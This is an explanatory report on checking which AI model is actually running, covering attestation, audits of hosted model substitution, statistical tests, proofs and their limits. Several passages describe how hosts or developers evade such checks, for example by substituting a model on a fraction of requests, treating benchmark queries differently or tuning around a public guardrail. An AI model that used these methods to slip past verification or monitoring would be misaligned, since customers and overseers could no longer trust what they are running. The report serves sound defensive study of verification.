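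The score was misleading even though the votes were genuine and Meta had disclosed that the tested model differed from the released one. A company that chose Maverick for its rank would have received a model that ranked about 30 places lower. If LMArena had published a hash of the tested model's files next to each score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that their files were different. If a model ran on its developer's servers, LMArena would have received only text, so it would also have needed attestation to know that the hash was right.

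### How often a host serves something else

Someone who rents a model from a hosting service also receives only text. The host can save money by running a smaller or compressed model instead. Under heavy load, it may also send requests to whichever version has spare capacity, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They studied how to detect such substitutions and did not survey hosts, though several other teams have.

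*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared hosted Llama models with the weights Meta published. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developers do not sell them. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked at gateways, which give access to several developers' models through one account. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used OpenRouter, a marketplace where many hosts offer the same open models. In the table, an endpoint is one model at one host.

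| Study | Tested | Deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints at nine hosts, summer 2024 | 11 (35%) differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 (46%) resembled a different model, and 3 more (12.5%) were unusually far from the official one |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 gateways, nine of them offering GPT-5 | At three of the nine, fewer than half of the answers looked like GPT-5's |
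| Mei and colleagues | 37 endpoints of two open models | 6 (16%) raised an alarm in more than a tenth of audits |

These percentages do not measure fraud, because a host can keep the right model and still change its output by compressing the weights, adding a safety layer or rewriting prompts (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). All six endpoints that stood out in Mei and colleagues' study used 4-bit weights, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's temperature setting. The test flagged each of the 26 ordinary endpoints in at most 7% of audits.

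Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from the developers' own services, using features such as the number and length of reasoning steps. It classified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5's, but only 13% of those from the worst gateway. Hidden instructions might explain some of that gap, but it seems likelier that most of it arose because the gateway was using a different model.

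Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, which looks like cost-cutting. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the answers resembled those of a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A dishonest reseller has little reason to make that substitution. The test may have confused closely related models, or the reseller may have used whatever model was available. Zhang and colleagues say that such a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

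In Zhang and colleagues' study, the test recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's score on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's service to about 37%. The researchers could not establish the cause. The finding matters even if every reseller was honest, because a customer who checked only which model was running would have missed the drop.

Substitution can also distort evaluation results. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such resellers. On one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

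### Running the audit inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, so that the hardware vouches for the link between a score and a hash. This also helps with a standoff between the two parties. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over questions that the developer could train on. The method has three steps:

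1. **Preparing the model.** If the full model is too big for the audit machine, the developer can compress it inside a trusted execution environment. The environment publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
2. **Running the audit.** The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test code and questions, encrypted so that only a freshly attested environment can read them. The environment runs the tests and publishes the overall score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
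3. **Serving the model.** Another environment downloads those statements, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash does not match. It can sign each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score.

The published pseudocode for the second step includes the hashes of the model and the test in the signed data but omits the score. If an implementer copied it literally, anyone could attach a different score to a valid signature. The accompanying text makes clear that the signature should cover the score too.

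With such a system, the supplier's overnight update in the warehouse would fail at the third step, because the server would not run the cheaper model until the log contained an audit of it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly show a court after an accident that the model driving at the time had passed an audit.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama-3.1-8B, with each weight compressed to about 4 bits. Amazon's environment could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model outside the environment and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

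| | Protected, no GPU, 4-bit | Unprotected, no GPU, 4-bit | Unprotected, GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the protected audit costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run ($5.80 ÷ $0.12) and is 110 times slower. They report two overheads that together account for the higher cost. Moving from a GPU to an unprotected processor multiplies the price by 21.7 ($2.61 ÷ $0.12), and adding the protected environment multiplies it by a further 2.2 ($5.80 ÷ $2.61). Their conclusion presents the 21.7-fold figure as the prototype's cost relative to a GPU, but that figure leaves out the cost of the protected environment.

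This overhead may be acceptable for a one-off audit. If each of the warehouse supplier's 3,000 simulated trips took 500 tokens, the test would cost $87 instead of $1.80 and take nine days instead of two hours. The delay is harder to accept when the model is in service. At 1.84 tokens a second, a ten-token decision takes more than five seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels about 11 metres.

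Most of this cost comes from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs have protected modes. Cai and colleagues ran a similar-sized Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request, for which the first token also took 9% longer to arrive. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version of their system to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. Both figures are for a small model that fits on one GPU, so they are weak evidence about a leading model spread over many.

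### Auditing one model as a stand-in for another

Schnabl and colleagues' first step allows a developer to have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one. They describe the audit as a valid approximation in that case. The signed statement from this step shows that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Their own results give a reason for doubt. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, and the uncompressed one 58.9%. With 500 questions each, chance alone makes that 7.5-point gap uncertain by about 6 points either way. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Part of the gap came from answers the scoring program couldn't read, since the compressed model got 57.4% right when those were left out. The two models gave almost the same number of toxic answers, 12 and 13 out of 500.

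A small average difference between the compressed and full models would not be enough to reassure the safety manager either, because the two might give way to people equally often but fail in different places. No signature in the chain would reveal this. Testing the compressed model in place of the full one has replaced doubt about which file was tested with doubt about how compression changes behaviour. The developer can avoid this new residual unknown by serving the compressed model, or by paying for an audit of the full one.

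### Statistical comparison of outputs

Outsiders can test a host without its cooperation by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues count how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the host, and *k* is that count, their statistic is the average value of

*k*(*x*, *x*′) + *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2*k*(*x*, *y*)

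The test measures the difference between two sources' answers, which is zero when both produce answers with the same probabilities. Estimates of this difference vary by chance, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks whether the real grouping gives an unusually large value. In trials with known changes, such as compression and watermarking, the test typically caught 77% of them with about ten answers per prompt, and an audit cost less than a dollar.

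Cai and colleagues found that a host could easily evade the test by sending only a fifth of requests to the compressed model. The test then raised an alarm barely more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. Other methods did no better at detecting compression. Classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Ordinary benchmarks gave nearly equal scores, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for one Llama model. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer those with the original model.

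Mei and colleagues designed their test for partial substitution. They run the claimed model on each reply and measure how surprising it finds every token. If *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance, the reply's score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

A host's own settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings their average close to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. An honest host produces a few of these, so the test flags a host only when the count exceeds a threshold of about five to eight in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

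If a host substitutes 10% of 200 replies, about 20 come from the other model, and more than a third of those might have to look odd for the test to detect the substitution. An unrelated model easily produces that many odd replies. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, for under $0.16 in fees. But it missed the previous release of the same model two times in three when replies were short. It almost never detected one deployment of that release in long replies, even at 25% substitution and with 400 requests. A supplier's overnight update could easily be a change between models this closely related.

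*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another test. On pairs of models that were different enough to qualify, it caught substitution 85% of the time when 30% of answers were substituted, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. The number of requests it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted answers. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat often. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit that put 96 questions, four times each, to 104 endpoints on OpenRouter for $7.20 in total.

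### Proofs and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. It then translates the model's arithmetic into equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. The customer has to trust the cryptography but does not have to trust a chip maker.

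The obstacle is how long the computation takes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would take nearly three years, compared with about 15 hours for Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

Jin and colleagues propose AFTune, a method that needs less computation and works for fine-tuning as well as for answering requests. It divides the model's layers into blocks. While the model runs at full speed on ordinary hardware, the host records the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes. The customer can use the hashes to detect any change made to the record afterwards. The customer later picks blocks that the host cannot predict, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them and compares the results with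 the record. Only one block at a time has to fit into the environment, so the method can handle models too large to run inside it.

If a fraction *f* of the blocks are wrong and the customer checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a host swaps the whole model on 10% of requests, every block in those requests is wrong, so checking one block from each of 29 random requests would catch it with 95% probability. If it tampers with only one block in 1,000, the same 29 checks would catch it less than 3% of the time.

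The comparison also has to allow for rounding, because the recomputed numbers never match the recorded ones exactly. Honest hosts fail if the tolerance is too tight, but if it is too loose, the check might miss a host that uses slightly less precise arithmetic. Because the check is run after the event, the safety manager could use it to find out that the wrong model drove a vehicle yesterday, but not to prevent it.

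| Method | What a pass supports | Cost | What the customer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested audit and serving | The model with this hash got this score and is the one answering | 48 times the GPU price in the prototype, probably much less on protected GPUs | The chip maker's hardware and keys are sound |
| Statistical comparison | The sampled answers look like the claimed model's | A few cents to a dollar per audit | The reference copy is genuine, and the host does not treat test requests differently |
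| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this answer | Up to 15 minutes per token | The cryptography is sound |
| Spot-checked records (AFTune) | The sampled parts of the computation were correct | Modest, according to Jin and colleagues, plus the recomputation | The checking hardware is sound, and the host cannot predict the samples |

For most customers in 2026, statistical tests were the practical choice because the other three methods need the host's cooperation, but they are also the only method of the four that can't tie a service to an exact file. A customer who can get attestation could still run a cheap statistical test alongside it, since the two fail for different reasons. Stolen chip keys could defeat attestation, but they would not make a substitute model's answers look right. A substitute chosen to pass the statistical test would still have the wrong hash.

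### What customers could buy in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, checked the documentation of four large providers as of 22 May 2026. None offered attested answers through its standard developer interface.

| Provider | Attested answers through the interface | Related products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Signatures on the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI | No | None documented |
| Google Vertex AI | No | Protected virtual machines and an attestation service; signatures on the model's reasoning and tool calls |
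| AWS Bedrock | No | Protected environments on Amazon's processors |

When a customer sends earlier reasoning back to Anthropic or Google, the provider can use its signature to confirm that its own model wrote the reasoning and nobody altered it. The signature does not show the customer which weights produced the answer, though a customer could assume it does.

None of the four offered zero-knowledge proofs either. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had tools for running evaluations, but none signed the results. Ansari thinks providers could offer attested answers within two to three years of a regulator requiring them, since the hardware is already on sale and they just haven't built it into these products. The survey did not cover Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

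Some other services offered attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute attests its servers to Apple's own devices, and Prem documents attested answers on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. A customer with access to a model's weights could also build an attested service on Google's or Amazon's protected machines. But buyers who used Claude or GPT through the developers' own interfaces had to trust the developers about which model was running.

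### When the weights run on the customer's machines

A developer whose customers run its model on their own computers has the opposite worry, that customers might copy the weights or load them into unapproved software. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard meant to prevent this. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

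The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the hashes of acceptable serving software. A key service checks the machine's attestation evidence against the manifest and, if they match, releases the model's key only to the attested software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, adds that the machine must keep renewing its permission. If it doesn't renew in time, it must stop serving and erase the key.

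OPAQUE's public demonstration is much weaker evidence than this description suggests. It runs the key service and the model server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The program releases the key for an approved software hash and refuses it for a changed one, which shows that it applies the policy correctly in those two cases. It loads no weights and uses no protected hardware. The standard's 91 automated checks also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but outsiders cannot confirm this by running the demonstration.

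The Weight Custody Manifest protects the developer, but the food distributor could use it too. Its safety manager could compare the weights named in the manifest with the hash in the evaluation report. The standard also calls for a second signature from a custodian, who runs the key service, so the supplier could not issue a new manifest alone. If the testing firm were the custodian, the supplier could not unlock a replacement model on the twelve vehicles without the firm's agreement. The supplier could still ship the replacement unencrypted, so each vehicle would also have to refuse any model that had not come through the key service.

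## What attestation does not establish

Passing attestation is not enough to establish that a vehicle is safe. Suppose a testing firm checks fresh evidence from all twelve vehicles each morning, and the hashes match the ones the evaluators recorded. The supplier's sales manager tells the distributor that the vehicles are safe because they are attested. That conclusion follows only if all the assumptions behind the attestation hold, the attested software is good at its job, and the information reaching it is true.

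### A safety filter that provably ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attested a safety filter (a guardrail) and measured how well it worked. They were addressing a problem with AI agents that strangers offer online. A developer may advertise a guardrail and then skip or weaken it, and users cannot inspect the agent because the developer keeps its instructions secret.

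In their design, the developer loads an open-source wrapper program into a trusted execution environment. The wrapper contains the filter's code, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper before the private agent loads. For each reply, the wrapper hashes the user's message together with the reply, and the hardware signs that hash along with the measurement. Because the wrapper is public, users can compute the expected measurement themselves.

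Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's protected hardware, and then tampered with it in three ways.

| Tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the filter's code | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the attestation | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the reply shown to the user | The hash of message and reply did not match | 100 of 100 |

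Detecting ten code changes out of ten does not, on its own, rule out a system that misses a quarter of them. The cryptography gives a reason to expect a lower miss rate, and the trials mainly confirm that the team built the checks correctly. The protected set-up made filtering and replying 25% to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. It also needed a server that cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

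The filter itself was much less reliable. It used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When the researchers tested it on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot messages, it caught 54% of the unsafe content. The other 46% would have gone through with a valid proof attached. The filter also raised false alarms, as 41% of the content it flagged was harmless. A second filter, which checks facts, caught 81% of false answers but also rejected about 39% of true ones.

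As with the sepsis alarms, the filter's precision falls when unsafe content is rarer. Judging by the published figures, about 23% of the test content was unsafe. If only 1% of a company's messages were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one, and staff would soon want to turn it off.

Jin and colleagues explicitly warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as proof of safety. Besides the filter's ordinary mistakes, there is a risk of deliberate evasion. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can practise on a private copy until harmful replies get through. For example, a financial news agent could give false advice with a valid proof. Hiding the filter would not help, because users could then no longer compute the expected measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that users insist on filters that researchers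 have tested and regard as best practice.

Bicakci makes a similar point about scoring grant applications. If the scoring rules favour a certain style of proposal, attestation proves only that the funder applied the flawed rules consistently.

The proof is still useful, because users learn nothing from a published recall of 54% if the developer has turned the filter off. They need both the accuracy test and the attestation to see that the filter in use is weak.

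### A model on someone else's servers

GPT-5.1 wrote the agent's replies in this experiment, running on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet. The measurement covered the code that made each request, including what it sent and to which address, but it could not cover GPT-5.1's weights because the protected environment never loaded them.

The same was true of the filter's own model, Llama Guard 3, which ran through OpenRouter, the marketplace that Mei and colleagues audited. A user could verify that the wrapper asked OpenRouter for a verdict from Llama Guard 3, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced it. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the service's certificate to make sure it has reached the genuine one. Users must decide for themselves whether to trust that service.

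Anyone can download the weights of the filter's model, so it could run inside the protected environment, which would close half of this gap. With 8 billion weights, the model would need a bigger machine. A customer cannot run GPT-5.1 this way, and none of the four large providers that Ansari surveyed attests answers through its standard interface.

Signed answers are a partial substitute. *AEX* (2026) proposes that a service sign each answer together with the request it received, so that a customer can detect a middleman who rewrote either one. *AEX* does not claim that this proves which weights or hardware produced the answer, or that the service added no hidden instructions. If the service is dishonest, the signature proves only that the service signed the answer, though this would still help a customer in a dispute because the service could not later deny the answer.

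### Files loaded after the measurement

In Jin and colleagues' design, the private agent loads after the hardware has measured the wrapper. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the protected environment, the agent could bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues recommend accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes flaws of this kind in a service that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages on protected servers without being able to read them. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the service before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. In one, the servers read configuration files after the measurement, and a malicious insider could have used those files to make a server run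 extra code. In another, the servers relied on unmeasured descriptions of their own hardware. In both cases, users' phones would have accepted the attestation.

Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain, and the servers verify the hardware descriptions at startup so that tampering changes the measurement. These changes illustrate the two general remedies, which are to treat an input as hostile and limit what it can do, or to measure it.

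The checking had faults too. WhatsApp accepted a server firmware's report of its own security patch level, although compromised firmware could report a false one. It now takes the patch level from a certificate signed by the chip maker, AMD. The attestations also lacked a nonce or timestamp, so someone who broke into a server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly addressed four. It left the other eight, all minor or informational, unresolved and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits expects other services to repeat these mistakes and recommends testing what happens when components misbehave or receive malicious inputs. An ordinary test, in which everything works and the attestation verifies, would not have revealed these faults.

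*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that not all deployments measure the file containing the model weights, although Linux already has a facility for measuring files.

The warehouse computer could hash the weights, the standing instructions and the floor plan whenever it loads them. It can't compare the workers' orders with a reference value, because nobody knows the orders in advance. The supplier has to use the second remedy for the orders, for instance by measuring a program that reduces each one to one bay number and one dock number and rejects anything else.

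### Software installed and answers computed

A computer can load the right files at six in the morning and still give wrong answers at noon, if malicious software has since taken over its memory. As Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, put it, attestation certifies which software is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. Proof of execution goes further, with evidence that a particular function ran to completion and produced a particular output:

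1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and names the function to run.
2. The device runs the function. A protected part of the chip guards the run and stops it if anything interferes.
3. If the function finishes, the protected part signs the challenge, the function's code, its input and its output.
4. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature is valid and everything signed matches what it expected.

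VECODI applies this to small neural networks on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors and motors. These chips usually have only tens of kilobytes of protected memory, far too little for a neural network. Kiri and colleagues leave the network in ordinary memory, and the protected part locks that memory against all other software. The function reads the sensor itself and runs the network immediately afterwards, so malicious software elsewhere on the device cannot swap the picture before the network processes it.

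On a commercial development board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time, which implies that a complete run takes about 1.2 seconds. During a run, the chip ignores interrupts, the signals that would make it switch to another job. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels about 2.4 metres during one run, so its emergency stop would have to be on a different chip.

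The proof also assumes that the protected code has no vulnerabilities, that the model's provider wrote the function correctly, and that nobody attacks the chip physically. If these assumptions hold, the distributor could use the method for a small camera that detects people. The language model that picks the route is much too big for a microcontroller, so the method would not work for it. For that model, the supplier would need attested serving with signed answers, or spot checks on recorded computations.

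A proof of execution also does not make the answer correct. The camera could prove that its network processed a genuine image and reported an empty aisle, even though a worker was crouching behind a pallet.

### The manufacturer and whoever holds the machine

Bicakci warns that a state with access to detailed chip designs might be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not. Customers have no practical way to rule this out, although forgery is harder when two independent manufacturers must sign, as Apple requires for its servers in Google's data centres.

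Attestation is also reliable only if the chip is kept physically secure. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys. Anyone holding such a key can sign a report describing software that no protected machine has loaded.

Intel (2025) responded that these attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). It advised relying parties to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and said owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position after the researchers extended their work to newer server processors.

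A manufacturer is entitled to exclude physical attacks from what its product protects against, and a guarded data centre makes such attacks much harder. But the relying party then has to account for the remaining risk, and may not realise this. A buyer told that the hardware keeps out even the machine's owner could easily assume that this includes an owner who physically tampers with it.

In a technical paper of April 2026, Intel (2026) lists its memory protection as covering secrecy, integrity and replay (restoring old memory contents) against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it protects secrecy only partly and does not prevent replay. An optional mode with integrity checks adds partial protection against alteration. AMD also regards physical attacks as out of scope, but according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released firmware fixes for one such problem in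 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. They want "proof of cloud", evidence that the hardware belongs to a known data-centre operator.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that a chip with a certain identity is in its inventory, and the verifier compares that identity with the one in the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel staff, specifies the format. Relying parties have to decide for themselves which signers to trust. The draft has no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement, so the expiry date matters. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's own software defaults to five years. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach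 point out that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and go on producing valid evidence. Under Intel's default, this could continue for up to five years.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how customers can already look up a chip's identity in a public registry of Google's machines and confirm that the evidence came from their own virtual machine. Flashbots, which runs services on protected hardware, has added the registry check to its software but would prefer Intel's endorsements, which any hosting company could adopt. It has also designed an alternative that checks the hypervisor as well, but this takes more work to integrate.

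None of this helps with a pallet carrier, which operates in a warehouse, not a data centre. Whether that is a problem depends on who is worried. The distributor fears that the supplier will replace the model, but the supplier would need physical access to extract a vehicle's key, and it has that only during service visits. The supplier, which fears that somebody will steal its weights, is more exposed because the distributor has the vehicles to itself every night.

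### Copies running without attestation

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. While the twelve vehicles pass their checks, the same weights could be running on a rented server with the filters removed.

The distributor can mostly ignore such copies, as long as none of them sends commands to its vehicles. Motor controllers that accept commands only from attested computers would ensure this. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar rule for messages, in which the user's phone checks the server's measurements against a record kept by a third party.

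A government that wants to know whether anyone is running a banned or untested model cannot find out by refusing connections. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to verify both that AI chips are being used as their owners declare and that there are no undeclared uses. Attestation helps with the declared uses. To find undeclared ones, inspectors have to account for all the computing in known data centres and search for hidden data centres.

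Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the sources that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical sources until much more research is done. Their scheme is for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and none of its methods is meant to find a stolen copy of a small model on a single server.

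### True signatures on false readings

A sensor's signature can be valid even when the signed reading is wrong. If loose pallet wrap hangs over a laser scanner, a genuine scanner with unaltered firmware will still produce a valid signature on a false report that the aisle is empty.

The proposal in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) has the same difficulty in an office setting. It lets an AI agent take an important action only after trusted sources have signed statements that certain conditions are met, such as that a licence is valid. The system verifies that a source signed the statement, but not that the statement is true. The facts can also change between the check and the action, as when someone revokes the licence. In the warehouse, a moisture sensor might sign a statement at 8:00 that the floor is dry, but if someone then leaves a freezer door open, the floor could be wet when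 a vehicle brakes at 8:20.

Reading the sensor inside a proof of execution protects the path from the sensor to the model, but not the path from the aisle to the sensor, which needs physical remedies. The supplier can make each reading expire after a fraction of a second and add a second sensor of a different kind, so that whatever blinds one is less likely to blind the other. The distributor's staff can also put a dummy in the aisle every morning and check whether the vehicle stops.

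### How much the safety manager can conclude

Waymo knew which software each of its cars was running, but the cars still drove past school buses. The table sorts claims the distributor might hear about an attested vehicle or the service behind it.

| Claim | Attestation | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A key certified by the chip maker signed this report after the verifier's challenge | Establishes it | Only sound cryptography and an honest verifier |
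| The report contains the hashes that the evaluators recorded | Establishes it | The evaluators' own reference values |
| A genuine chip measured these files | Supports it with added assumptions | Nobody has extracted the key or subverted the start-up process |
| The tested model is running now | Supports it with added assumptions | The measurement included the weights and settings, and nothing has altered them since |
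| The advertised filter checked this reply | Supports it with added assumptions | A signature covering the reply, and no way around the filter |
| This model computed this answer | Supports it with added assumptions | Proof of execution or attested serving, with no unattested outside service |
| The server is in a known operator's data centre | Supports it with added assumptions | A current ownership record and an honest operator |
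| The filter catches unsafe content | Leaves it open | Accuracy tests on content like the customer's |
| No copy is running elsewhere without safeguards | Leaves it open | Inspections, whistleblowers and other evidence from outside the machine |
| The aisle is empty when the scanner reports that it is | Leaves it open | Different kinds of sensor, and regular tests on site |
| The vehicle gives way to people in this warehouse | Leaves it open | Sound tests that match the customer's settings, staff and floor |

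## How reports can state and reduce what remains unknown

Evaluators can't answer every question that attestation leaves open, but they can write each one down in a form somebody can act on. A general disclaimer such as "performance may vary in real-world use" is true of every system on sale, so a safety manager can't use it to decide anything, and no test could show that it has stopped applying.

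### Doubts attached to a particular claim

Safety engineers have a more useful way to state what remains unknown. In an assurance case, also called a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue, with evidence, that it is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in such an argument. A deficit may be trivial, such as the possibility, in the paper's insulin pump example, that a word processor corrupted the design document.

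Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to attach each doubt to the step of the argument it affects. In the warehouse, "the evaluators may have tested a different version" attaches to the 3,000 simulated trips, because it is a doubt about the evidence. "December's staff may write orders differently" attaches to the description of who uses the vehicles. Engineers can then respond in four ways, which for the damp floor by the freezer doors might be:

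- changing the design, for example by fitting tyres with more grip
- changing the operation, by keeping vehicles away from the freezer doors
- adding an independent source of evidence, such as braking tests on the real floor
- extending the existing tests, by simulating more slippery floors.

The first two can work even if the doubt is never resolved. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise relies on the wider system for safety when the AI's own reliability remains uncertain.

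No team can remove every deficit. Hawkins and colleagues would accept one if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument would hold up without the claim. They give both kinds of reason for accepting the risk that a patient might alter the insulin pump. Nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The second reason is much stronger, because a lack of reports is weak evidence unless somebody has been looking for tampering.

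Recording doubts separately doesn't guarantee that anyone takes them seriously. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists weaknesses of current practice that include confirmation bias and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise.

### How much auditors take on trust

The remaining doubts also depend on how closely the evaluators could look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

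| Level | Typical length | What the auditors take on trust | What they could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Most of what the company tells them | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
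| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The two highest levels were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and their dates for these levels assume that large investments start soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all such developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

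A level describes confidence in the auditors' conclusion, so a high-level audit could find that a company's safeguards are very poor. The third column lists the assumptions behind a whole class of audits, as METR's table did for one evaluation. It also shows at which level auditors stop taking the fifth premise, that the running system is the tested one, on trust. At AAL-2 they check that the systems they examine are the ones in service, and at AAL-4 they add hardware attestation.

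This scheme would be of limited help to the distributor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They designed the levels for developers of general-purpose AI. When they checked their risk categories against 300 recorded incidents, they excluded those involving Waymo's cars as out of scope. An audit of the company that made the vehicle's language model would not cover the brakes, the scanner or the supplier's own software.

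### Findings that lapse

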